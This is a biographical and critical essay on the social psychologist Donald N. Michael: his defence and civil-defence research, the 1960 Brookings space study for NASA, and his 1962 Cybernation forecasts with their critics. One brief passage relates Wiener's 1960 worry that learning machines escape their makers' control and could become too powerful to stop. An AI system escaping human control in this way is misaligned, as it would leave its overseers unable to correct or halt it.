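# Donald N. Michael: social psychologist, policy analyst and futurist

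## His life, training and posts

Donald N. Michael (1923–2000) was an American social psychologist. He spent the first half of his career doing research for government bodies and advising them, much of it in Washington, and the second half teaching at universities and writing about planning. Social psychology is the study of how other people, groups and institutions shape what a person thinks and does. Michael used it to examine how civilians would behave under atomic attack, what spaceflight might do to society, how computers would change work and government, and why organisations find it so hard to plan. He was also an early figure in futures studies, the organised study of possible futures, which aims to inform present decisions as well as to predict. Oxenfeldt (1973) reviewed the field and described its subject as the whole of society, especially the direction, speed and effects of social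 change. He found futurists discussing topics from population growth and religion to weather control.

Michael's most reprinted work is the pamphlet *Cybernation* (1962). The title was his word for automation and computers together, which he argued would disrupt employment and democracy. An article in the American left-wing magazine *Dissent*, also titled *Cybernation*, said the pamphlet threw about the harshest light on the country's future of any recent writing. In 2014, a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, *Donald N. Michael on our future cybernation*, quoted his forecast of a small, almost separate society of people in rapport with advanced computers.

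Others know him for his work for NASA. In 1960 he led a team at the Brookings Institution, a policy research institute in Washington, that advised the new space agency on which social studies to commission. The team's long report has about two pages on the possible discovery of extraterrestrial life, according to Brookings' *Communications, Technology, and Extraterrestrial Life*. Planners and futurists associate him with the idea that an organisation should plan in order to learn. In a memorial note to Michael's *Some observations regarding a missing elephant* (2001), the journal *Futures* called him one of the intellectual fathers of futures studies. Millett (2010), in *Don Michael*, thought that Michael seldom got credit for his early work on the psychology of planning.

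Stephen Millett, a futurist, gives a short account of Michael's whole career in his review of a posthumous volume of Michael's essays. He never met Michael and relied partly on a friend who had been Michael's student. Selin and Collyns's year-by-year bibliography is a useful check on his account because it shows which organisations published Michael's work and when, though an organisation can publish a person's report without having employed them.

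### Education

Michael took degrees in physics and in psychology, from Harvard and Chicago. Millett does not say which degree came from which university or give any years, and neither *Futures* nor Brookings provides these details. A natural guess is that Michael took the physics degree first, because everything that Selin and Collyns list from 1951 onward is social science or commentary on public affairs.

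The earliest publications in the bibliography are works of social science from 1951, when Michael was 27 or 28. UNESCO published his study of the technique of international conferences, and a journal of opinion research published his paper on using the concept of culture to analyse public opinion. In April 1954 he contributed a paper, "Cybernetics and Human Behavior", to a course at the Army Medical Service Graduate School in Washington. Cybernetics was the mathematician Norbert Wiener's name for the study of communication and control in people and machines. Eight years later Michael formed the word "cybernation" from it.

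### Defence and civil defence in the 1950s

Millett describes Michael as a defence engineer, futurist and planner for the Pentagon in the early Cold War. The Pentagon connection is easy to support. The engineering is harder to support, because the reports and papers listed for these years are about how people learn, what they believe and how they behave under stress, and any engineering work he did was unpublished.

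His first military papers were about teaching with films. The Human Resources Research Laboratory issued one in December 1951, and the Air Force Personnel and Training Research Center issued another in March 1954. Also in 1954, he wrote a confidential report on how exposure to atomic attack would affect ground troops in combat. It was for the Weapons System Evaluation Group, which served the Joint Chiefs of Staff. Such confidential work implies that he had a security clearance and worked closely with the Pentagon, though he could have done so as a consultant.

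Michael worked on civil defence from 1955. That year the Federal Civil Defense Administration published his and H. Williams's observations of its communication and control centres during an exercise called Operation Alert. He also testified to a Senate subcommittee about civilian behaviour under atomic bombardment. In June 1956 he testified to a House subcommittee about shelters and evacuation. In both years the Industrial College of the Armed Forces issued papers he had written on the psychological effects of an attack. By then he was 32 or 33 and testified regularly on civil defence, regardless of his employer.

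His February 1957 paper in the journal *Operations Research* seems to have come out of this experience. It was about the factors that limit how useful a social scientist can be in military systems analysis, and he cited it in the 1962 pamphlet.

His next employer was probably Dunlap and Associates, a research firm in Stamford, Connecticut. The firm issued his "Motivating Tomorrow's Scientists" in April 1957. In May 1959 it issued secret and unclassified versions of a survey, written with T. S. Irby, of conditions affecting the proficiency of Polaris missile submarine crews. The two years between these reports and the secrecy of the second make a staff post probable, but no account of his life mentions one.

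### Brookings and the space study

Michael published "Man Into Space", a proposal for social research, in *American Psychologist* in June 1957, four months before the launch of Sputnik, the first satellite. In 1958 he and the anthropologist Margaret Mead wrote the summary and recommendations for a group of papers on the same theme in the *Annals* of the New York Academy of Sciences. This work helps explain why Brookings put a psychologist with a defence background in charge of a study for NASA.

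According to Brookings, the team delivered its report, *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs*, to NASA's Committee on Long-Range Studies in December 1960. Selin and Collyns date it December 1961. The earlier date must be right, because the House Committee on Science and Astronautics received the report in April 1961 and then reprinted it.

It is unclear when he joined Brookings and when he left. If Dunlap did employ him up to the Polaris survey, he moved to Brookings between May 1959 and December 1960. Millett's account goes straight from the Pentagon to Michigan and omits Brookings.

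### The Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions

The pamphlet on cybernation came from the Center for the Study of Democratic Institutions in Santa Barbara, California. The Center was an offshoot of the Fund for the Republic, which the Ford Foundation had created and endowed in the early 1950s. The two shared a New York office. The pamphlet lists the Fund's board of directors, and the Fund held the copyright but placed no restrictions on the text's use. Robert M. Hutchins ran both organizations, as president of the Fund and chairman of the Center's consultants.

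Those consultants included the theologian Reinhold Niebuhr, the physicist Isidor Rabi, the Supreme Court justice William O. Douglas, the publisher Henry Luce and Clark Kerr, president of the University of California. The pollster Elmo Roper chaired the Fund's board. Michael's name appears in neither list. The title page of his pamphlet describes it as a report to the Center, which is how an institution might label work by an outside author. On present evidence he was an outside author, with no known office or staff position at the Center.

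The newest items in the pamphlet's footnotes are newspaper stories from July 1961, so he was still working on the text that summer, at least seven months after the NASA report. The first printing is dated January 1962 and the second March 1962. Selin and Collyns note a Western Union telegram about the pamphlet, dated 14 February 1961. If the year is correct, he and the Center may have been in touch about a year before publication. But the year could just as well be a mistake for 1962, when the pamphlet was newly out in February.

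### Between Brookings and Michigan, 1961–1967

These years are the worst documented of his working life, but among the most productive. He published *The Next Generation*, a book on the prospects of young Americans, in 1965. During this period he also lectured for the Voice of America, spoke at a Department of Labor seminar on manpower policy and gave evidence to several committees of Congress. None of this shows who employed him. "On Consulting as a Psychologist", a short piece in the June 1962 newsletter of the Society for the Psychological Study of Social Issues, suggests that he earned at least part of his living as a consultant.

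One affiliation is on record for Michael, the Institute for Policy Studies. The moderator introduced him with it in Riverside Radio's *Automation and technological change; Social implications of automation*, a panel discussion broadcast from New York on 30 September 1964. The surviving transcript is rough (it turns his fellow panellist Leo Cherne into "Leo churn"), but the affiliation recurs from the opening announcement to the sign-off, with small variations in the name, so a transcription error is unlikely.

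Richard Barnet and Marcus Raskin, both former government employees, formed the Institute for Policy Studies in 1963, so Michael cannot have been there earlier. The date and names come from *Institute for Policy Studies* (1977), a hostile report in which the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research group, called the institute "avowedly radical". It is unclear from the broadcast whether Michael was a salaried fellow or a visitor, or how long he stayed. He kept his official audience despite the connection, appearing before congressional committees in 1966 and again in the spring of 1967.

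He may also have been involved in town planning. Selin and Collyns list his essay "The Planning Workgroup", which appeared in a 1996 book about the creation of Columbia, Maryland, a new town that the developer James Rouse planned in the 1960s. Judging by its title, the essay could be a participant's memoir or an outsider's account.

### The University of Michigan

In 1967, at about 44, Michael changed careers and began teaching at the University of Michigan. Millett gives the year, and the bibliography is consistent with it: a Michigan research centre issued a report by Michael in January 1968. Millett does not give Michael's exact title, his department or the year he retired.

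The research centre was the Center for Research on Utilization of Scientific Knowledge (CRUSK), a unit of the university's Institute for Social Research. According to the University of Michigan's *Centers & Institutes*, the institute grew out of a small survey project that the university's Regents set up in June 1946 to study public opinion. The project became the Survey Research Center later that year. According to the Institute for Social Research, the center merged with the Research Center for Group Dynamics on 1 February 1949, and the combined body took its present name.

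CRUSK studied how research findings reach the people who could act on them, and why they often do not. Its staff were writing on "knowledge utilization" by 1965, and one of its early projects was a social science curriculum for schools. Donald Pelz, a psychologist who studied the social conditions under which scientists do good work, directed it from 1974 to 1979, according to the Institute for Social Research's *ISR’s Don Pelz remembered* (2016). The center suited Michael, who had already written about what keeps social scientists from being useful to the military and what helps or hinders the acceptance of new methods in education.

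CRUSK issued four of Michael's papers: a January 1968 report on driving behaviour, two working papers in 1971 on why organisations resist long-range social planning and on technology and culture, and a 1976 paper on the limits of organisations' ability to respond to change. The evidence for an appointment is stronger here than it was with Dunlap, because Millett independently places him at the university and research centres mostly issue working papers by their own people. He probably divided his time between teaching and CRUSK. During the Michigan years he also published *The Unprepared Society* (1968) and his main book, *On Learning to Plan—And Planning to Learn* (1973).

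He joined the Club of Rome in the same period. This international group of scientists, officials and business people had sponsored *The Limits to Growth* (1972), a computer-based study of whether population and industry could go on expanding. The journal *Futures* says he joined in the "pioneering days" of that study but doesn't give a year. The bibliography is consistent with this. It includes an invited paper at a conference called Limits to Growth '75, held in Texas in October 1975, and an essay that the U.S. Association for the Club of Rome reprinted in a book in 1982. Non-members could also have contributed to either, so the evidence for his membership is the statement in *Futures*.

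### San Francisco and the last years

When he retired from Michigan, Michael moved to San Francisco and kept writing. He probably moved around 1980, since CRUSK issued its last paper of his in 1976 and organisations in the San Francisco area published three of his pieces in 1980. These were two reports from SRI International, a research institute in Menlo Park, and an article in the newsletter of the Association for Humanistic Psychology. He stayed in touch with Washington, and in 1982 he contributed a paper on social change and legislative behaviour to a report for the Congressional Research Service.

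In San Francisco he became associated with the Global Business Network, a consulting firm founded in 1987 that specialised in scenarios. Each scenario is a detailed story of one possible future, and clients test their plans against several of them. Millett reports that Michael took part in early scenario projects and liked the method because stories provoked unconventional thinking. The firm reprinted one of his essays in 1995, so the association lasted some years, but Millett doesn't specify whether Michael was employed there. Napier Collyns, one of the two compilers of the bibliography, was a founder of the firm.

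Saybrook Graduate School in San Francisco gave Michael an honorary Doctorate in Humane Letters in October 1998. His acceptance speech, "Some Observations Regarding a Missing Elephant", appeared in the *Noetic Sciences Review* the following year. He died on 5 November 2000, a few weeks after submitting it to *Futures*, which published it in 2001.

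## Experiments, surveys and the NASA study, 1951–1961

During the 1950s Michael worked mainly as an empirical researcher, and his questions became steadily harder to test. He started with an experiment on high school students watching a film, and by 1960 he was advising a government agency on how societies might react to possible future events.

### Learning from films

Michael's earliest known experiment was about audience participation. He tested whether people learn more from a film if a teacher occasionally stops it to ask them about what they have just seen. He reported the results to the Air Force in December 1951.

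He showed about 640 high school students a film on civil defence against the atom bomb. He divided them into eight groups to vary three conditions independently. Half the groups wrote down their answers, while the others answered only in their heads. Half learned the correct answers after responding. Half knew in advance that they would be tested.

Half of the test's questions had already come up during the film and half were new, which made it possible to examine why questions help. Students should do better on the whole test if questions make them more attentive, but only on the questions they have practised if the benefit comes from practice alone.

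Students who took part did considerably better than students who simply watched, but only on the points they had practised. Learning the correct answers had the largest effect. It made no significant difference whether students wrote their answers or just thought of them, or whether they expected a test.

The gain from giving students the correct answers is less impressive than it sounds, because Michael had in effect told them the answers to half of the test. He also tested everyone at the end of the film, so the experiment could not show how long the gains lasted. Still, the results suggest that a teacher who wants a class to remember certain facts from a film should ask about those facts and then give the answers, and can skip the written work.

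Selin and Collyns's *Donald N. Michael Publications 1950s* lists a 1953 paper on the same subject by Michael and the psychologist Nathan Maccoby, probably the journal version of this experiment. Two collections on programmed instruction reprinted the paper in the early 1960s. Programmed instruction breaks a lesson into small steps, each with a question and an immediate answer, so its supporters had an obvious interest in the finding about correct answers.

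Michael's other research paper of 1953 was a cross-cultural study of closure, the tendency to see an incomplete figure, such as a circle with a gap in it, as whole. Gestalt psychologists regarded closure as a general law of perception, and comparing people from different cultures is one way to test it. Similar responses across groups would support the law, but differences are harder to interpret, because people who have never taken a psychological test may be reacting to the test rather than the figure. A 1958 textbook of readings in perception included the paper, so it had some standing among specialists.

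### Behaviour under nuclear attack

By 1955 Michael was trying to work out how people would behave in a real atomic attack, which he could not test by experiment. Only Hiroshima and Nagasaki had suffered one, and Japan was already exhausted by war. Conventional bombing in the Second World War and peacetime disasters offered many more cases, but on a smaller scale and without radiation. Anyone who testified about how American civilians would behave, as Michael did to a Senate subcommittee that year, had to argue by analogy from these cases.

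The analogies soon got weaker. Michael's 1955 paper for the Industrial College of the Armed Forces was about atomic attack, but his March 1956 paper for the college was about attack with thermonuclear (hydrogen) bombs, which nobody had ever used against a city.

In 1955 Michael observed Operation Alert, a civil defence exercise. An observer at such an exercise can see whether warnings arrive, whether messages pile up and whether the staff know who is in charge, but not whether the same people would stay at their desks if they thought their families were dying. In February 1960 Michael presented results from a study of how to manage large fallout shelters, another problem that researchers could partly study in peacetime. Researchers could learn much less from peacetime observation about panic and morale, which matter most for civilian behaviour under bombardment.

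Michael published the Senate testimony in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* in May 1955. The same month, the journal *Psychiatry* published his article on the bomb and "selective inattention", a psychiatric term for failing to notice things that would make one anxious. This subject was easier for a psychologist to study, because people were already ignoring the bomb.

Michael's 1957 paper dealt with the limited usefulness of social scientists in military systems analysis. Systems analysts compare whole weapons systems, including their crews, by estimated cost and effectiveness, preferably in numbers. They might want to know what fraction of a crew would still be working an hour after an attack. A social psychologist could tell them which conditions make people more likely to keep working, but had no good basis for estimating the fraction. Michael argued in his 1962 pamphlet that planners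 neglect what computers cannot process.

### Public opinion after Sputnik

Michael disputed the common claim among American politicians and journalists that the Soviet launch of Sputnik in October 1957 had shocked the public. In an article for *Air Force Magazine/Space Digest* in June 1960, he called the satellite's "impact" on public opinion a myth, and he returned to the subject in *Public Opinion Quarterly* that winter.

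A launch's effect on public opinion is difficult to establish from polls. A poll taken afterward can show that people are worried, but only comparison with an earlier poll that asked similar questions can show that they have become more worried. Even then, other news may explain the change. It is also easy to mistake alarm among editors and officials for public alarm.

*Summary of Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960), the official summary of his NASA report, helps explain why such a myth would matter. It suggested that the public probably paid only selective attention to space, as it did to other matters outside daily life. But people were constantly claiming that space was changing attitudes. True or not, these claims could influence both the public and how officials read public opinion, so a government might respond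 to a national mood that hardly existed.

Michael's own samples were not always good. In April 1959 he wrote an article for the *Saturday Review* on what its readers thought about putting people in space, but the readers of a literary weekly are a poor guide to national opinion.

### The NASA study

The Space Act of 1958, which created NASA, made long-range studies of the benefits and problems of peaceful space activities an objective of the American space programme. In November 1959 NASA hired Brookings to design a programme of these studies. Michael's task was therefore to advise NASA on what to study, and the report, dated December 1960, should be judged as a research agenda.

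He had seven main collaborators, including Raymond Bauer of the Harvard Business School and Richard Meier of the University of Michigan. The group met for two days every month and interviewed over 200 people. Midway through, they held a two-day conference with 14 others from organisations such as the RAND Corporation, the United Nations and the National Science Foundation. Michael wrote the final draft and was primarily responsible for the conclusions.

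The specialists who reviewed parts of the draft included Margaret Mead, with whom Michael had written about space in 1958, and Nathan Maccoby, his co-author on the film research. Another reviewer, Scott Buchanan, was a consultant to the Center, so Michael's project had a link there more than a year before the Center published his pamphlet on cybernation.

Interviews like these are good for collecting ideas but poor for measuring how common an opinion is, and the team mostly respected this limit. Business executives sounded enthusiastic about space, but Michael and colleagues wanted further research on how deep the enthusiasm went. They also found disillusion and cynicism among some of the scientists and engineers in the space programme, but said that nobody knew how widespread it was.

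#### Questions instead of predictions

The team asked how space activities might affect society and which factors would make one outcome more likely than another, but declined to predict what would happen. They thought it impractical to speculate more than twenty years ahead, and perhaps more than ten, because an unexpected invention or social change could cancel the effect of any development in space. They left out some possibilities, such as rockets powered by nuclear fusion and face-to-face meetings with extraterrestrials, because these would change the world too much for research to be worthwhile.

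A separate volume of notes, *Footnotes for Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities* (Michael, Baranson and colleagues, 1960), quoted an article by Samuel Cohn on the difficulty of estimating federal spending. Cohn argued that forecasters tend to underestimate large changes because they project the programmes they already have or can reasonably imagine. As an example, he asked how many people twenty years earlier had seen missiles as more than comic-strip fantasy.

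Although the team had refused to make forecasts, it did make some, mostly hedged. It expected communication satellites to carry telephone calls before they carried much television. It thought meetings by closed-circuit television might become routine and hurt hotels and travel companies. It doubted that spacecraft systems for recycling air, water and waste would be worth using on earth within twenty years.

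#### Choosing what to study first

With so many possible studies, NASA needed a way to choose. The team gave high priority to research that met criteria of five kinds:

1. The results would have important applications to the social consequences of particular space activities.
2. NASA or others needed the study urgently, to deal with operating or policy problems in current or imminent projects.
3. The work could not wait, because researchers had to start gathering data or developing methods now to have them in time.
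4. The study would significantly advance the peaceful and scientific use of space.
5. It would add exceptionally to the methods, facts or theory needed to understand or foresee the social effects of space activities.

The list's weakness is that its criteria have no weights, so they do not settle whether an urgent study of little theoretical interest should come before a less urgent one of greater interest. Michael and his colleagues left the final choice to NASA, which would have to consider its budget and the researchers available.

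The study's most useful idea is that some research cannot wait. The team wanted continuing surveys of what Americans knew and expected of Project Mercury, NASA's first programme to put astronauts in space. The surveys had to begin before the first astronaut flew to provide a baseline for later answers. They also had a practical purpose, because failures might disillusion the public if it was as optimistic as some people alleged.

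They proposed a unit inside NASA, with at least three senior social scientists, to run the programme. It would have access to the agency's technical plans and to the officials concerned with the agency's overall interests, and it would contract out much of the research. The team thought insiders would notice important technical developments early and have a better chance of getting their findings used. They wanted a study's intended users to help define it at the start.

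#### The main subjects

Much of the advice was about the social arrangements a technology would need. The team expected weather satellites, for example, to give many countries hurricane and typhoon forecasts fairly soon, but warned that a forecast does not ensure that anyone acts on it. Leaders have to decide what to announce, and the public needs to know what to do and have the time and means to do it. Michael knew this problem from civil defence. The team recommended starting research at once into how countries could prepare.

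They saw that good forecasts could also do damage. If farmers in several parts of the world responded to seasonal forecasts by growing the same crop, they could all have bumper harvests at once. A prediction of bad weather on the French Riviera could hurt the regional economy before any rain fell.

The team wanted NASA to study who should own and control communication satellites, and whether an international agency should run services that were unprofitable or likely to cause international unrest. They also wanted research on how people learn from television, especially where few could read. They were cautious about claims that seeing world events on television would make people more tolerant, because the available evidence did not guarantee it.

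Their most worrying example was telemetry, the remote measurement of an object or person by instruments that transmit the results. The team thought that surgically implanted devices could one day send medical data to central computers, allowing doctors to monitor patients continuously outside hospital. But the same devices could track emotional states, and the team noted that governments and institutions might use them in ways "not acceptable to the democratic ethic". They proposed research on setting up "watchdog" groups to alert the authorities to the uses and consequences of technologies from the space programme.

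Perhaps the most ambitious proposal was for systematic methods of setting priorities between competing scientific and social programmes. The team called this urgent because space was competing with other needs for money and skilled people. Social science alone cannot set these priorities, because they depend on what people value.

#### Extraterrestrial life

The report is best known today for its short passage on discovering intelligent life elsewhere. The team thought a discovery was not likely in the immediate future but could happen at any time. If it happened within twenty years, it would most probably be through a radio telescope picking up signals from another solar system. They also thought explorers might find artefacts on the Moon or a planet.

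They did not claim to know how people would react to the discovery of other beings. According to Brookings, they expected it to be front-page news everywhere and thought it might make people feel more united. But messages would take so long to travel that the existence of other beings might become just another fact of life. The reference site daviddarling.info quotes one reason for such unity, the old assumption that "any stranger is threatening".

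In the summary's most alarming sentence, Michael and colleagues wrote that some societies sure of their place in the universe had disintegrated on meeting a superior society, while others had survived in a changed form. The comparison is loose because those societies met in person, often with conquest and disease, and a faint radio signal from another star would bring neither. The team recognised, however, that the nature of the communication would be crucial.

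They recommended continuing study of what people felt and understood about the possibility of a discovery, and research into how peoples and their leaders had behaved when they faced dramatic and unfamiliar events. For the latter, daviddarling.info reports, they suggested looking at past hoaxes, waves of UFO sightings and the 1938 radio play *War of the Worlds*. One question for researchers was how, and in what circumstances, leaders might present the news to the public or withhold it, and for what purpose.

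The team proposed secrecy only as a subject for research. They took no position on whether it was wise, and they did not say that anyone had found extraterrestrial life. Believers in a cover-up have nonetheless made much of the question about secrecy. Richard C. Hoagland, a proponent of conspiracy theories, argues that the report supplies a motive for hiding a discovery and so is evidence that the government is hiding one. NASA's catalogue classes *Proposed Studies on the Implications of Peaceful Space Activities for Human Affairs* (Michael, 1960) as a contractor's report, meaning outside advice. Brookings' president noted in his covering letter that the findings were the authors' and did not necessarily reflect the views of others at the institution.

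The report was not secret either. On 15 December 1960, about two weeks after that letter, *The New York Times* ran a wire story headlined "Mankind is Warned to Prepare For Discovery of Life in Space". A House committee reprinted the whole report the following year.

#### What came of the advice

What NASA did with the recommendations is much less clear. Brookings' 2014 account describes the advice and the congressional reprint but no action by the agency. It is unknown whether NASA ever hired the three social scientists.

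In *A Research Approach to the Impacts on Society of Peaceful Space Activities* (1960), a paper for an international astronautical congress, Michael again argued that society would need substantial research to benefit from the opportunities of space. In 1961 he and Herbert Krugman, who had reviewed part of the NASA draft, edited an issue of the *Journal of Social Issues* on the social psychology of human spaceflight. In 1963 NASA published his paper on the social impact of space activities in the proceedings of a seminar it held with the United States Information Agency.

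## Forecasts about computers, work and government, 1962–1967

Michael and his team had mostly refused to make predictions in the NASA report. Just over a year later, in January 1962, the Center published his pamphlet *Cybernation: The Silent Conquest*, a bold forecast of how computers and automation would change American work and government over the next twenty years or so.

### The word and the assumptions

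Michael wrote about two kinds of device. Automation meant machines that sense and move things, such as a robot that oils clock parts on a conveyor belt. Computers did logical work and made decisions very quickly. Many systems, such as a computer-controlled oil refinery, did both, so he wanted a single word for the whole range.

Other writers soon gave "cybernation" a narrower meaning. In *Statues of Daedalus* (1965), the socialist writer Michael Harrington used it only for automated machines connected to computers. A journal article, *The Sociological and Ideological Assumptions Underlying Cybernation* (1966), also defined it as the combination of automated machines and computers. Michael's definition included office computers that controlled no machinery, and much of his argument is about offices.

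Michael thought cybernation might differ fundamentally from earlier mechanisation, because firms would redesign whole processes and not just replace workers one task at a time. Electronics firms, for example, had automated mainly by switching to printed circuits, which need no wiring. Similarly, if builders automated, they would design houses without bricks.

He set out his assumptions in a footnote. International relations would stay much as they were, and weapons would still make up a large share of the economy. Cities and population would keep growing, and there would be major discoveries in other fields, including medicine and psychology. He also assumed that Americans' attitudes and goals would not change much. This last assumption matters most, because he rejected or doubted many remedies that he thought depended on attitudes changing faster than they do.

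### Wiener and the control of machines

Michael relied heavily on a 1960 article in *Science* by Norbert Wiener for his view of what computers might become. Wiener described a program that learned to play checkers and could beat its programmer after 10 to 20 hours of play. He concluded that such machines escape the complete control of their makers.

Wiener worried that a machine might be too powerful to stop, but also that people might not realize in time that they should stop it. The designer of a learning machine does not understand many of the steps by which it reaches its conclusions, so people may have the means to prevent a disaster but no reason to think one is coming.

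Michael expected that within two decades machines outside the laboratory would think as well as "most middle-level people". Checkers was weak evidence for this because, unlike much of a manager's work, the game has fixed rules and a clear winner.

### Who would lose their jobs

Michael listed several attractions of cybernation for employers, including fewer union negotiations and better information for managers. But his argument depended mostly on competition. Once one firm cut its costs with machines, its rivals had to follow or lose business, whatever the effect on society. He thought countries faced the same pressure, since Western Europe and the Soviet Union were automating too.

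He expected factory workers to suffer early. Production jobs in the chemical industry had fallen by 3% since 1956 while output had risen by 27%. Unions said manufacturing had lost 1.5 million blue-collar jobs in six years. Black workers were especially vulnerable because their steadiest work had been in the docks, mines and factories that were now automating, and employers elsewhere discriminated against them.

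Michael disputed the usual view that service industries would take on the displaced workers. He pointed out that in 1960 the Census Bureau used 50 statisticians for tabulations that had taken 4,100 in 1950. The Bell telephone system was handling 50% more calls than ten years earlier with only 10% more staff. He thought shops would need fewer clerks as customers got used to serving themselves, and that banks could replace tellers once a computer could recognise fingerprints.

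Michael thought middle managers were at risk as well. He took this forecast from Harold Leavitt and Thomas Whisler, who had argued in the *Harvard Business Review* in 1958 that computers would take over much routine planning. A few middle managers would join top management, while others would lose pay and status. Michael doubted that displaced managers could find similar jobs elsewhere, because other firms and the government would be buying computers too.

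None of this was his own research. Ten of his 22 footnotes cite newspapers or news magazines, and three cite union leaders' testimony to Congress. He gave no source for the census figure, which covers one task, not the bureau's whole staff. He also compared car industry employment in 1955, a boom year, with a November figure from a February 1961 magazine. The country was then in recession, which probably explains part of the fall.

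The unions' figure was at least plausible. Commentary's *Automation and the State* reported a Bureau of Labor Statistics estimate that technological advance had eliminated over a million manufacturing jobs between 1953 and 1959, although some people disputed it. Michael lacked evidence about the economy as a whole, including the jobs that growing industries were creating.

### Why the losses would be hard to see

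Michael argued that a chief effect of cybernation was "not to hire rather than to fire". A firm that stops replacing people who leave has no mass layoff for newspapers to report. The effects would also appear in one town or industry at a time, and changes in the wider economy would obscure them. By the time anyone recognised a national problem, the machines would already be running. Removing them would be expensive, and no firm would want to do so unless its competitors did too.

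The observation about hiring had already appeared in *Time* in February 1961, under the headline "The Automation Jobless . . . Not Fired, Just Not Hired." Michael cited the article three times and used it to argue that government would probably respond too late.

### Retraining, shorter hours and public works

Retraining had worked for some office staff, but Michael doubted that it would help most displaced workers. Michigan's director of employment security said that two-thirds of the unskilled and semi-skilled unemployed had less than a high school education. A new retraining programme in California had drawn only 100 applicants in six months. Retraining is also of little use unless it leads to a job, so someone has to work out which jobs will last.

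Michael thought shorter hours at the same pay could help where machines left part of a job for people to share, but not where the whole task disappeared or the new work needed different skills. He expected some low-paid workers on short hours to look for second jobs, and thought those who failed to find one might become bored and aggressive. He worried less about well-paid professionals, who already valued learning and would probably use their free time well.

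He took public works more seriously. There was plenty to do, and a large enough programme might stimulate the economy and return many people to private employment. But the programme would require continuous central planning, and if it failed to revive private hiring, the government would have to support a large part of the population indefinitely. Businesses that automated in the name of free enterprise might therefore weaken it.

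### Government by computer

Michael's argument about democracy is separate from his argument about jobs and would matter even with full employment. He thought government had to use computers because its problems involved too much data for people to process in time. Much of the data was confidential, and only the government could afford to collect it on such a scale, so early access to it would give officials power.

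Michael then imagined that opposition parties could see the government's data and programs and run their own computers. He thought most citizens would still be unable to judge which program rested on better assumptions, so publishing everything would not be enough to restore public control.

He argued that this had already happened in the debate over nuclear weapons. One side accused its opponents of ignoring facts that came from computers, and the other objected that the policy was immoral. As an example of planners neglecting what computers cannot process, he cited civil defence, where they had paid little attention to how survivors would feel and organise themselves. He saw one possible benefit, which was that computers might encourage governments to look beyond the next budget, because statistical models need long periods to work out.

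Michael was describing a general difficulty with expert advice, which computers might make worse. He noted that an intelligent layman could not judge disputes between economists either.

### No moratorium

Michael considered a legal ban on developing cybernation but rejected it. Science already depended on computers, and better computers depended on research in almost every science, so a ban would have to stop most new technology. It would also leave the country unable to compete abroad.

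He had little faith in milder controls. Federal regulators had seldom used their powers vigorously, and antitrust law prevented firms from agreeing to slow down. Unions might lose too many members to resist. He concluded that some control was necessary but would require more national planning than Americans accepted.

Michael expected that in twenty years machines would do most of the routine factory and office work that could be automated. The small, separate group who understood advanced computers would probably have to train from childhood, as intensively as ballerinas. Others would have jobs that needed judgement and a high level of training. Much of the population would work short hours at public tasks that the government had reserved for people, and might come to accept rule by an elite. He thought that if life in such a society seemed pointless, people might eventually go to war to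 destroy the technology.

### Supporters and critics

The pamphlet spread quickly. Selin and Collyns list reprints in the trade magazine *Computers and Automation* in March 1962 and in a book the same year, and later French and Italian translations. A Senate subcommittee on employment also reprinted part of it.

*Dissent* accepted Michael's data as authoritative but went further than he had. President Kennedy had objected when electrical workers won a 25-hour week. *Dissent* considered his objection irrelevant because the question would soon be whether industrial workers had any hours at all, though it conceded that this prediction might be too extreme. Michael's own forecast was about routine tasks and did not depend on that prediction.

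Günther Eckstein gave West German readers a cooler account in *Brief aus New York* (1963), finding the study somewhat sketchy and its treatment of shorter hours inadequate. Michael did argue that shorter hours cannot save a task that has disappeared, but he gave the argument only a paragraph. Eckstein also described Michael as programme director of a peace research institute in Washington, which helps fill the gap in the record of Michael's career after Brookings.

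The Marxist writer Paul Mattick (1962) made a more fundamental objection in *The Economics of Cybernation*, arguing that Michael had considered what machines could do but not how much of it capitalism could pay for. Mattick argued that firms automate only when they expect a profit, that replacing the country's existing factories would take generations, and that the taxes needed to support the unemployed would reduce the profits that paid for new machines. He also doubted that a country could reach 20 million unemployed without a political movement for change arising.

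Michael had partly anticipated this, writing in the pamphlet that unemployment might reduce consumers' buying power and so make cybernation less profitable, but that competition would still push firms to adopt it. But Mattick had the better argument about how fast cybernation would spread, because Michael never estimated what the change would cost.

By 1965 other critics were attacking the whole idea of an automation crisis. That January, *Look*, *Fortune* and *The New York Times* published favourable articles on the new technology within days of each other, according to Dissent's *Real News and Automated Villains*, which called them a counterattack. Charles Silberman of *Fortune* then published a book, *The Myths of Automation*, that accused Michael, among others, of having "grossly exaggerated the economic impact of automation", according to Kirkus Reviews.

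The most useful exchange was with the sociologist Daniel Bell. In *The Bogey of Automation*, an essay for *The New York Review of Books*, Bell (1965) complained that people argued about automation from spectacular examples. He reasoned that if machines were rapidly replacing workers, output per hour of work should be rising much faster than before. It had grown by 2% a year from 1909 to 1947 and by 3% since the war, but the largest gains were in farming, and the postwar rate in manufacturing was only 2.5%. Bell blamed unemployment on slow economic growth in the Eisenhower years.

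He also had a survey of 1,325,000 federal employees in ten agencies. Computers had displaced 1,628 of them over three years. Of those displaced, 77% moved to other jobs at the same level and no more than 2% lost their jobs.

Michael replied in November 1965 in a letter from the Institute for Policy Studies. He argued that national averages hide severe effects in particular places, and that it would be surprising if such an early stage of cybernation showed up in crude statistics. He wrote that organisations had spent ten years learning to use computers and would now use them more effectively. He also doubted that American society could have full employment without a war.

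Bell answered that Western Europe and Japan had enjoyed full employment for ten years without one. He wrote that automation means fewer workers for each unit of output, but that the total number of jobs depends on how much people and governments want to buy.

Bell won the argument about the economy as a whole, but his federal survey was weaker evidence than he thought, because a count of displaced employees leaves out people the agencies never hired. Michael had made this point in 1962 but, oddly, did not use it in his letter.

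### How the forecast turned out

The twenty years covered by Michael's forecasts ended in 1982. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted about 66.7 million employed civilians in 1962 and about 99.5 million in 1982. Michael had used a projection that the labour force would grow by 20% over the period. It grew by more than half, and most of the newcomers found work. Even manufacturing employed more people in 1982 than in 1962.

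Michael's forecast about women's employment was particularly wrong. He expected women to face higher barriers to work as routine office jobs disappeared, but the number of women with jobs rose from about 22.5 million to about 43 million.

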